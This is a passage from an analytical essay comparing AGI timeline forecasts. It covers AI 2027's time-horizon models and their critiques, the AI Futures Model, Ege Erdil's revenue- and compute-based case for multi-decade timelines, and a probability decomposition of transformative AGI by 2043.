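| Learning the company's own specialities | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
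| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Most of FutureSearch's extra time comes from large codebases, work without tests, and the allowance for anything else. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for the time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, so the forecasters disagreed most about the gaps for which they had the least data. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which sets out FutureSearch's reasoning, says that forecasters working within a fixed framework struggle to consider every factor.

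*Comments on AI 2027* includes a more general objection, that people are poor judges of which abilities a job requires and keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. A reply from the *AI 2027* side accepts the warning and gives the example of chess, which people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play well. But it argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding work than RE-Bench is.

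The group's final forecasts also allowed for factors outside the models. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Thresholds of six weeks and ten years could lead to the same year largely because of the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. He gave 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which doublings take longer and longer. Jurkovic gave these three cases 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

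With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the shrinking series runs 4.5, 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and so on. The steps never reach zero, but their sum has a limit. A series that starts at T and shrinks by a fraction α at each step adds up to T/α, which here is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months:

| Doublings | 80% horizon | Length of the latest doubling | Months since the start | Months at a constant 4.5 |
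|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 3.3 months | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 1.7 months | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 18 days | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 6 days | 43.1 | 135 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 0 | 45 | Never |

If we count from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. If the doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would only just have passed Jurkovic's six weeks by then.

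Nobody knows the right threshold, but the choice hardly matters near the limit. The shrinking series reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 29 months and Lifland's after about 37, while constant doublings would take 45 and 73 months. However, the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 1%, after 37.5 years.

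The expected speed-up in research from AI mattered about as much as the shape of the series. Without it, and with Lifland's threshold and the adjustments for cost and unreleased models, the shrinking series ends in about July 2028 and the constant one in about July 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the full calculation, which includes the speed-up and uses his central values, gave January 2027 for the shrinking series and September 2028 for the constant one, so the speed-up cut both waits nearly in half.

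### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through both the write-up and the code. The write-up described the shrinking doublings in words, so titotal turned them into an equation for the horizon H after t months:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

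H₀ is the starting horizon, T is the first doubling time and α is the shrinkage. With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero at t = T/α. Past that point the equation gives meaningless answers, such as the negative number with an imaginary part that titotal got for 2030. This doesn't by itself discredit the curve, because the model stops using it once the AI has reached the threshold. But many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal wanted evidence for this one. The simulations also held α fixed at 10%, although it was among the numbers that affected the result most.

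The starting horizon, H₀, doesn't affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite, because it only multiplies the result. A Reddit user tested this by changing the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If every doubling took the same time, making up the difference would take another 13 years, but because each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold only about 15 months later.

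titotal also found the arguments for the curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one day to two. At 10% per doubling, it would have to be about 60% as large. titotal doubted this even for people and doubted it more for AI, which learns from examples. There are many tutorials for short tasks and few for projects that last a year. METR's faster trend since 2024 was poor support too, because a single move to a faster exponential would look the same. A further argument rested on companies releasing their models sooner after training than they used to. If that had happened, titotal pointed out, the true growth rate would be slower than the release dates suggest, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

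The write-up also differed from the code. It described growth as exponential, but growth became faster than exponential once the code added AI's contribution to research. For RE-Bench, the write-up showed a fitted S-curve, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had adjusted by judgement. The most serious mismatch was a bug in how the code interpolated AI's contribution, which Lifland estimated as a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. He had meant to interpolate the amount above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole factor and gave 3.06. Run backwards in time, the code's method also implied that earlier AI had made researchers slower than having no AI.

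Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. Correcting the bug delayed Lifland's median under the time-horizon method by about nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group argued that errors of this size are normal in a young field and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but corrections alone moved the median by more than two years, which shows that the model's precise dates were unreliable.

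Lifland replied to the nanosecond test that the ease of the next doubling depends on what the AI can already do. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the curve, so its doubling time should also be longer. Changing only the starting horizon mixes numbers from two different points on the curve. This answers the test, but the forecaster then has to know how far along the curve today's AI is, which is hard to tell from the data.

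### Whether time horizons should become infinite

Lifland still expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, and now gives this a probability of about 90%. His main argument starts from METR's definition, which measures tasks by how long people take to do them. An AI that was better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. He also thinks that longer tasks rely more on general skills, such as planning and correcting one's mistakes. In his interview with AXRP, he suggests that an AI able to do hundred-year tasks needs few new skills to do five-hundred-year tasks, while one going from one-minute to five-minute tasks has to learn many separate things.

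The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that an AI can be better than people without having an infinite horizon, because METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can finish a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI finishes it 30% of the time, the AI is far more reliable than people, but its 50% horizon is below one hour. Lifland agrees that METR's definition has this quirk and prefers one in which the person always finishes eventually.

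Even if he is right about infinity, the argument doesn't show when growth would reach it. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and turn sharply upward only near the end. Lifland expects a gradual change, with AI getting better at long tasks in particular, so that its success rate falls less steeply as tasks lengthen. He says this doesn't seem to be happening yet. To set the shrinkage, he estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and then chose the closest match that his simple formula allowed. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. He says the two biggest limitations of using time horizons are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about the threshold.

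### The AI Futures Model in three stages

In December 2025, the group replaced its first model with the AI Futures Model, which measures progress by effective compute instead of calendar time. Progress in this model slows when companies can't get enough chips and speeds up when AI does useful research.

The model's first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that could use 5% of a project's compute to do all its coding as fast as human coders working without AI. The model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes a certain amount of effective compute, usually less than the previous doubling. It then projects how quickly effective compute will grow from the company's chips, human staff and help from AI. Lifland told AXRP that he expects growth in chips and staff to slow because investment can't keep rising at its current rate for many more years, and because Anthropic's research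 staff has been roughly tripling annually, which can't last into the 2030s.

The middle stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The model's term for this skill is research taste. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if faster coding speeds up research a lot. That speedup depends on how scarce compute for experiments is.

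In the final stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers two opposing effects: AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find as research advances. To see which is stronger, the group asked how long successive doublings of research speed would take if only taste improved. If each doubling takes less time than the last, research speed runs away by the same arithmetic as before. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so infinitely many would fit into little more than three times the length of the first.

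With Lifland's central values, each doubling in the new model takes 20% longer than the last. Taste alone then doesn't produce runaway acceleration, though growing compute still drives progress. The uncertainty is very large. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as fast as in the old model. Some simulations went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stalled until the company had more compute. Short timelines and fast takeoffs tended to occur together. Doublings shrank faster than in the old model in 35% of the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027.

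The model leaves out several things that critics regard as bottlenecks. It has no separate term for data and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would delay the automated coder a little, at least if AI-generated training data turns out to be unreliable. The model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Including these effects would shorten the last stage, because AI that helped make more chips would ease the constraint on compute. The model also omits the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour might switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

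Lifland adjusted his own forecasts for these gaps. With his numbers, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032 because of data and possible mistakes in the model. He also raised the chance of superintelligence arriving within three years of the automated coder from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because of hardware and the economy. His adjustments suggest that the omissions make the automated coder look slightly too close and the later steps slightly too slow, so they don't all favour the critics.

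### Why the new model gave later dates

To compare the two models, the group used Lifland's central values and a single milestone, the superhuman coder. The new model put it in December 2031. The old one had put it in January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth, or September 2028 with exponential growth, so the delay was between 3.25 and 5 years. The group traced the five-year version to four changes:

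| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Companies' compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Software progress also requires experiment compute | About 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The largest change corrected an assumption that Lifland and Jurkovic hadn't noticed they were making. In the old model, AI that made research twice as fast would make software improve twice as fast for as long as the help lasted, which ignores diminishing returns. In an extreme case, each doubling of software efficiency requires twice as much work as the last. A team that works twice as fast then gets one doubling ahead of an ordinary team, but after that both improve at the same rate. Returns may actually diminish more slowly, but any decline reduces what early AI assistance can achieve.

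The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up progress toward the superhuman coder. The bug that titotal found accounts for about half of the overestimate, and the rest came from an optimistic assumption about how the speed-up would grow between the present and that milestone.

New evidence accounted for little of the change. The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which added about 0.6 years. The rest came mostly from better modelling. Two of the five years came directly from including the scarcity of experiment compute and the slowing growth of inputs, both of which critics emphasise. The bottleneck objection was therefore partly right about the first model, but if the new model represents these bottlenecks correctly, they delay the date by two years rather than decades.

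### The forecasts since December 2025

The two main forecasters' medians for the automated coder, after their personal adjustments, have moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December, Kokotajlo set his median a year later than the model's, as a precaution. He also widened the range, giving a 9% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Lifland's range was wider still, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085.

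By April, both forecasters' medians for AGI, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define in these forecasts as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, had moved about a year and a half earlier. The group measured this change from slightly earlier starting points than before, late 2029 and early 2032. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time after METR revised its suite and tested new models. They also gave some weight to commercial success. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

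In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Besides time horizons, the model can now use coding uplift or the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share every part of the model except how they set that compute requirement, and the same few people chose the numbers for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen a simplified version of the uplift forecast before he set his own values.

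The August revision also slowed the final stage slightly. The earlier version assumed that a company benefits from a better algorithm immediately, but the company has to train a new model first. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suspected that similar delays were still missing, so he added a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert AI in a quarter of his simulations. He also thought the forecast was overconfident, and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

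Since August, all the forecasters' dates have assumed that companies go as fast as the technology permits. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for political or voluntary slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the apparent change in the dates since April may therefore come from clarifying this assumption.

Lifland's median forecast moved more than two years later and then back, ending close to where it began. In April 2025 he gave 2030 for the superhuman coder, and in August 2026 he gave January 2030 for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone.

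### Measured numbers and guesses

The model's equations can make its output look more empirical than it is. Its creators say that only some of the numbers rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The main ones for coding and research taste are these:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes at 80% success in the April 2025 model | METR's measurement |
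| Doubling time of the horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) in April 2026 | A choice among measured trends |
| Shrinkage of each doubling | 10% in the first model, 8% in Lifland's later estimate | Mostly intuition, with a loose check against past data |
| Horizon of an automated coder | 3 years, later 1 year (Kokotajlo) | Guess |
| Coding uplift today | 2 (Kokotajlo) | Judgement between conflicting studies and surveys |
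| Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's | About 4 | Estimate, which Lifland raised slightly after a new evaluation |

How fast AI's research taste improves is especially uncertain. The group first estimated it from how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance at other skills. In August, Lifland raised his estimate after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which had tested research taste directly. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on problems with checkable answers.

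Kokotajlo tested how much his forecast depended on the shape of the curve. In December 2025, the model gave 2029 for the automated coder with his numbers. When he replaced shrinking doubling times with a constant one and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months that METR had found for recent models, the date moved back to 2030. So if the recent pace holds, his forecast no longer needs faster-than-exponential growth to give a date around the end of the decade. If the pace falls back to the long-run trend, the date is about five years later without such growth, which nobody has yet observed. Kokotajlo cautioned that someone who believes in constant doubling times probably also has a different idea of what a long time horizon means, and should choose a different threshold to match.

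## The case that other inputs must grow too

Extending a trend doesn't always give an early date. Ege Erdil, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), extended the growth of AI revenue instead of test scores. He estimated that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. Erdil worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he doesn't doubt that AI will eventually do most jobs. He thinks chips, data and the wider economy will have to grow along with AI's abilities, and that this will take decades.

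### A date from revenue

Erdil starts by arguing that nobody has measured a trend that ends in the automation of remote work. No benchmark tests for it. Wages as a share of US income have barely moved, and extending that trend would put automation a century or more away. He suspects that people with short timelines are extrapolating from their impression of how impressive AI has become, without knowing how impressive it must be to do most remote jobs.

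Erdil considers revenue the most reliable trend, and Nvidia's revenue the best version of it. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter, and it sells chips to the large technology companies as well as to AI developers. To set a threshold, he estimated what the world pays for remote work. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so a simple global estimate is $30 trillion. He lowered it to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

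He expects growth to slow well before then. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, which is linear rather than exponential growth. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thinks is far too pessimistic. His precedent for a slowdown is the internet, where companies' revenue grew from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. After inflation, he counts at most two more doublings in the quarter-century since. His preferred forecast lies between linear and exponential growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

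Erdil says the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any slowdown would give a date decades away. A simple calculation suggests it matters a good deal. Suppose revenue has to double seven times, from $156 billion a year to $20 trillion, and the first doubling takes a year. Without a slowdown, this takes seven years. If the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, it takes about ten years. A 20% fall gives 15 years, and only the 30% fall gives a multi-decade forecast, of 26 years.

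The threshold also matters more than under exponential growth, because the last doublings take the longest. With a 30% fall per doubling, a $2 trillion threshold would be reached in a little over six years instead of 26. A lower threshold is plausible, because AI might do the work for much less than people's wages, and the company that makes the chips would receive only part of what customers pay. But a threshold based on wages already allows for adoption, so Erdil's date is for a later event than the arrival of the first AI able to do every remote job.

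The expected slowdown had not reached the leading AI developers by August 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were then growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

### Enough computing power for a workforce

Erdil also estimated how much computing power it would take to replace human workers. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or nearly 10^25 for everyone alive. If chip prices keep falling at their recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations 20 years from now. Spending $10 trillion a year would then provide 10^26 operations a second, around ten times the total for all human brains. Erdil takes 20 years as a reasonable default for when AI's work would overtake people's in economic importance. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips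 together could perform 4 × 10^21 operations a second, the equivalent of four million brains.

The estimate assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as a person to do the same job. Erdil's evidence is the low revenue per chip. The world had AI computing power equivalent to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and the AI industry's annual revenue was probably in the low tens of billions of dollars. That is about $10,000 per chip, close to the world's economic output per person. Revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, although AI had become far more capable, and the industry had increased its revenue by running more chips.

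Revenue per chip is an imperfect measure of productivity, though. Competition pushes the price of AI towards the cost of running the chips, so customers may get much more value than they pay for. An average over all chips is also a poor guide to what their best use could achieve.

Replacing a whole workforce needs far more chips than building one AI that can do any of its jobs. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published a month before his essay on multi-decade timelines, Erdil (2025) used the same figure for the brain to estimate when a human-level AI might exist. A brain running for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations. AI developers had already passed that amount in training, but they lacked an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil reasoned that evolution can't have used more than 10^45 operations to find that algorithm, and that AI developers had so far used between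 10^26 and 10^30. He treated each further factor of ten, up to 10^45, as equally likely to be enough. He expected total computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of at least 15 factors of ten and give about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true chance was probably higher.

In the same essay, Erdil also argued that forecasters who start from AI's current uses will underestimate its impact, because most of its future value will probably come from tasks it can't do yet. A well-known 2016 list of what AI could do included neither programming nor answering questions. Extrapolating from revenue has the same weakness, since today's revenue comes from today's abilities. Erdil's multi-decade forecast depends on new abilities arriving slowly enough to keep revenue near its trend.

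### Moravec's paradox

Erdil expects the remaining abilities to be hard because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very difficult for machines, and vice versa. Computers could multiply huge numbers long before they could recognise a cat, and robots are still bad at housework.

In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have needed to see, move and pursue goals for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for evolution to make brains very good at these things. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess and mathematics are much newer. People are bad at the newer tasks compared with what is possible, so machines can overtake them fairly easily.

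We can guess which tasks evolution has refined from how much people differ at them. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast from March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared chess with everyday physical skills. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap this wide suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess. Nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture about equally well, which suggests that a machine will need to be close to the limit of human ability before it is useful at all. Erdil presents this as a tendency with exceptions.

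The paradox is also why he doubts that AI workers will be extremely fast. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of research OpenAI's Deep Research does. Models now generate long chains of reasoning before each action, which makes them slower and more expensive. If the trend continues, the last remote jobs AI learns to do will be those where its advantage is smallest.

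One of his favourite examples was Anthropic's model Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. Claude had read so many guides that it could tell a stuck player what to do, yet it spent days stuck in one cave. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) observed the same gap in programming in *How to fully automate software engineering*. AI already beat most software engineers at narrow coding tasks, but engineers still had to supervise it closely. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In METR's November 2026 results, models were still worse at tasks that called for judgement, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

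Besiroglu made a rough forecast from the history of such abilities. In ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained perhaps three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning. That is one every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in compute. He suggested that AI might still need to stay coherent over long projects, act independently, and fully combine text with images and other inputs. At the old pace, gaining those three abilities would take nine years. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before it took up a noticeable share of world output, and at the old rate that growth would yield only one more ability. The estimate depends on how one counts abilities, and some may need much less compute than others. Patel pointed out that teaching models to reason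 had taken only a small fraction of the compute used to train them. Besiroglu replied that it looked easy only because developers had spent years building the large models and data that made it possible.

Moravec's paradox can also favour early dates. Scientific reasoning is new in evolutionary terms, so Erdil expects AI to become good at it relatively early. This supports forecasters who think that AI will automate AI research before most other jobs. Erdil answers that researchers also have to follow vague instructions, work in enormous codebases and decide which problems matter, so he doubts that AI research will be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

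### The "horsepower explosion"

Even a very intelligent AI would be only one input to economic growth. Besiroglu told Patel that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam engines enormously increased the power available to industry, but agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed over the same period, and people moved from the countryside to cities. Besiroglu thinks these other changes were perhaps as important as the engines.

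Erdil expects AI to depend on similar changes, including upgraded supply chains, new techniques in other industries, and customers for the new products. He doesn't think a lack of good reasoning is the main thing holding back the world economy. For example, he argues that automating mathematics alone wouldn't produce a flood of new technologies, because science also needs many other things that could limit it.

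Both men nevertheless expect explosive growth eventually, and in their interview with Patel they discussed rates above 30% a year. Once AI can do most jobs, the economy can use the extra output to build chip factories, power stations and more AI workers, which produce still more output. Widespread use of AI also generates training data. Patel asked why a company couldn't do all this in one place by building a city of robot factories in the desert. Erdil found that more plausible than an explosion based on software alone, but said chip production depends on materials and suppliers from around the world, which would be very hard to reproduce on one site.

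In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates AI research and only later transforms the economy. Erdil expects AI to automate much of the economy first and progress to accelerate afterwards, because he thinks research is limited by data and by compute for experiments. He gives only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. However, he calls his arguments against such a speedup "not very strong".

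Neither man relies on regulation to explain the delay. Erdil thinks people overestimate its power because they are thinking of housing, nuclear energy and supersonic flight, where removing the rules would have brought much smaller gains than automating most work would.

### Multiplying the steps

A more extreme version of the argument lists everything that has to happen and multiplies the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), makes this argument. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, while Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed on a large scale.

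They divided this into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The second column below gives their estimates. The third illustrates how much the result changes with more optimistic values for four of the steps.

| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 64% |
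| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 50% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 70% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 90% |
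| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 4% |

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes success at the earlier steps. If it doesn't, the answer can be badly wrong, because the steps are correlated. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easier than expected and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. In the other, it is harder and each has a 30% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 60% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%, but the true chance of all ten succeeding is 17%, nearly all of it from the easier world. Each success is evidence that we live in that world, so the correct probability rises from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second, 84% for the third and almost 90% for the last.

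Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They say their estimates already assume much faster construction of chip factories and power stations than would happen without AGI. They also increased their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because AGI would alarm governments, and such correlations make the product of the probabilities smaller. The remaining dispute is whether they adjusted enough. To estimate the probability of the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine that engineers have already succeeded at four things that look very hard today, and it is difficult to be optimistic enough about what those engineers would do next.

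Alternative routes also raise the total probability. For example, the second step requires AI to learn skills quickly, because people take years to learn many jobs from experience. But developers could instead train one AI slowly and then copy it millions of times. If that route also had a 40% chance of working, independent of the first, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this problem by defining their steps broadly.

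Early AI could help with the steps that follow. An AGI that cost too much for ordinary work might still be worth using to design chips, robots and more efficient versions of itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect some help with robots but less with chips, whose energy efficiency is approaching physical limits. The illustration assumes more help in all three areas. Together with the second route to learning, this raises the result tenfold, but only to 4%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that 10% is hard to reach under their definition. But moderate revisions to four guesses are enough to change the result tenfold, so the method can't support a figure as precise as 0.4%.

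The 16% for running costs depends especially on how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure, though they allow that AI might need far less. At the chip prices Erdil expects in 20 years, computing as much as a brain does in an hour would cost about one cent if his figure is right and $1,200 to $12,000 if theirs is. Using his figure would remove most of the difficulty from this step.

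The paper is also a weaker case against short timelines than its title suggests. An AGI that does only cognitive work needs neither robots nor mass production, and it could exist while still very expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that the algorithms will be invented by 2043, and a 24% chance of both that and fast learning. Most of the further reduction in their estimate comes from requiring AI to be cheap, to have robot bodies and to spread through the world economy without a major interruption.

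### Whether faster and smarter AI would loosen the constraints

The main reply to Erdil is that he treats AI workers as replacements for ordinary people, with about the same speed and intelligence. A company with a limited number of chips wouldn't spread them evenly over every remote job, because it could run a few models much faster, at a higher cost, and give them the most valuable work first. By Erdil's figures, the chips of 2024 had the computing power of four million brains, which is tiny compared with the world's workforce but many times the research staff of all the leading AI companies. If AIs doing research and engineering were as able as the best people and worked 50 times faster, they might improve chips, software and robots long before AI could replace most office workers.

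Speed of thought must matter, since technology would surely advance far more slowly if every scientist and engineer thought 50 times more slowly. But a loss from slowing people down doesn't imply an equally large gain from speeding them up. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, dividing labour by 50 cuts output to about 4% of its former level, while multiplying labour by 50 doesn't quite double it. Erdil can therefore accept that slower scientists would greatly hold back technology and still expect only a modest gain from faster ones.

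But the formula may be wrong to treat greater intelligence as more of the same labour. A brilliant engineer can also make scarce inputs go further by designing a chip that uses less energy or choosing an experiment that answers several questions at once. In the formula, that is like adding capital as well as labour, which raises the ceiling. This argument is strongest where better designs or decisions can reduce a shortage, and weaker where progress has to wait for a physical process, such as building a factory, or for people to change how they work.

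Erdil responds that better leadership can't fully make up for missing resources. He told Patel that an army with excellent leaders but only 100 soldiers won't get very far. He also admits that the evidence is poor, since no one has seen what would happen if the whole AI industry had 30 times less compute. In his essay, he accepts that AI workers have advantages people lack, since a company can train a model once and run many copies, or use its chips to replace only the most productive people. He expects these advantages to make AI much more productive in the long run, but says they already exist and haven't raised revenue per chip. This is reasonable evidence about the AI of early 2025, but weaker evidence about AI that could do a top researcher's job, which didn't exist then.

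### Have Erdil and Besiroglu changed their dates?

Erdil's timelines had already shortened before he published the 20-year estimate. In November 2023, his median estimate for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely was about 40 years away. In the podcast with Barnett, he said about 30 years. He had expected the leading AI companies to take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by early 2025 he thought they might do it by 2028 or 2029. In April 2025, he told Patel that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive in about 2045. He doesn't appear to have published a newer median.

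Besiroglu told Patel to take about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecast, which gives 2040 or 2041. A year later, at a Stanford forum in April 2026, he predicted about five years of gradual automation followed by an acceleration, with "very widespread automation" in one to three decades, according to Stanford GSB's *Stanford Leadership Forum Showcases Lessons from the Global to the Local* (2026). That range, 2036 to 2056, includes his earlier date, so there is no sign that he has changed his forecast much. Many other forecasters did change theirs. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks both men's forecasts among others, reports that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

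Besiroglu has said he would change his mind if an AI could finish a newly released video game it had never seen, with no guides to learn from, or if OpenAI's revenue reached around $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion wouldn't have changed his forecast much, because he already thought it fairly likely.

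## The comparison with fusion power

Besiroglu's objection to the phrase "intelligence explosion" has a parallel within a single technology, fusion power. Between 1969 and 1995, the main measure of progress in fusion physics rose about 40,000-fold, yet no fusion machine has supplied electricity to a grid. Critics of short timelines use fusion in two arguments. One is that physicists understand fusion far better than anyone understands AGI. The other is about forecasting a technology from one of its inputs.

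### What the triple product measures

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that would damage any solid container and cool on contact with it. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. The main alternative uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

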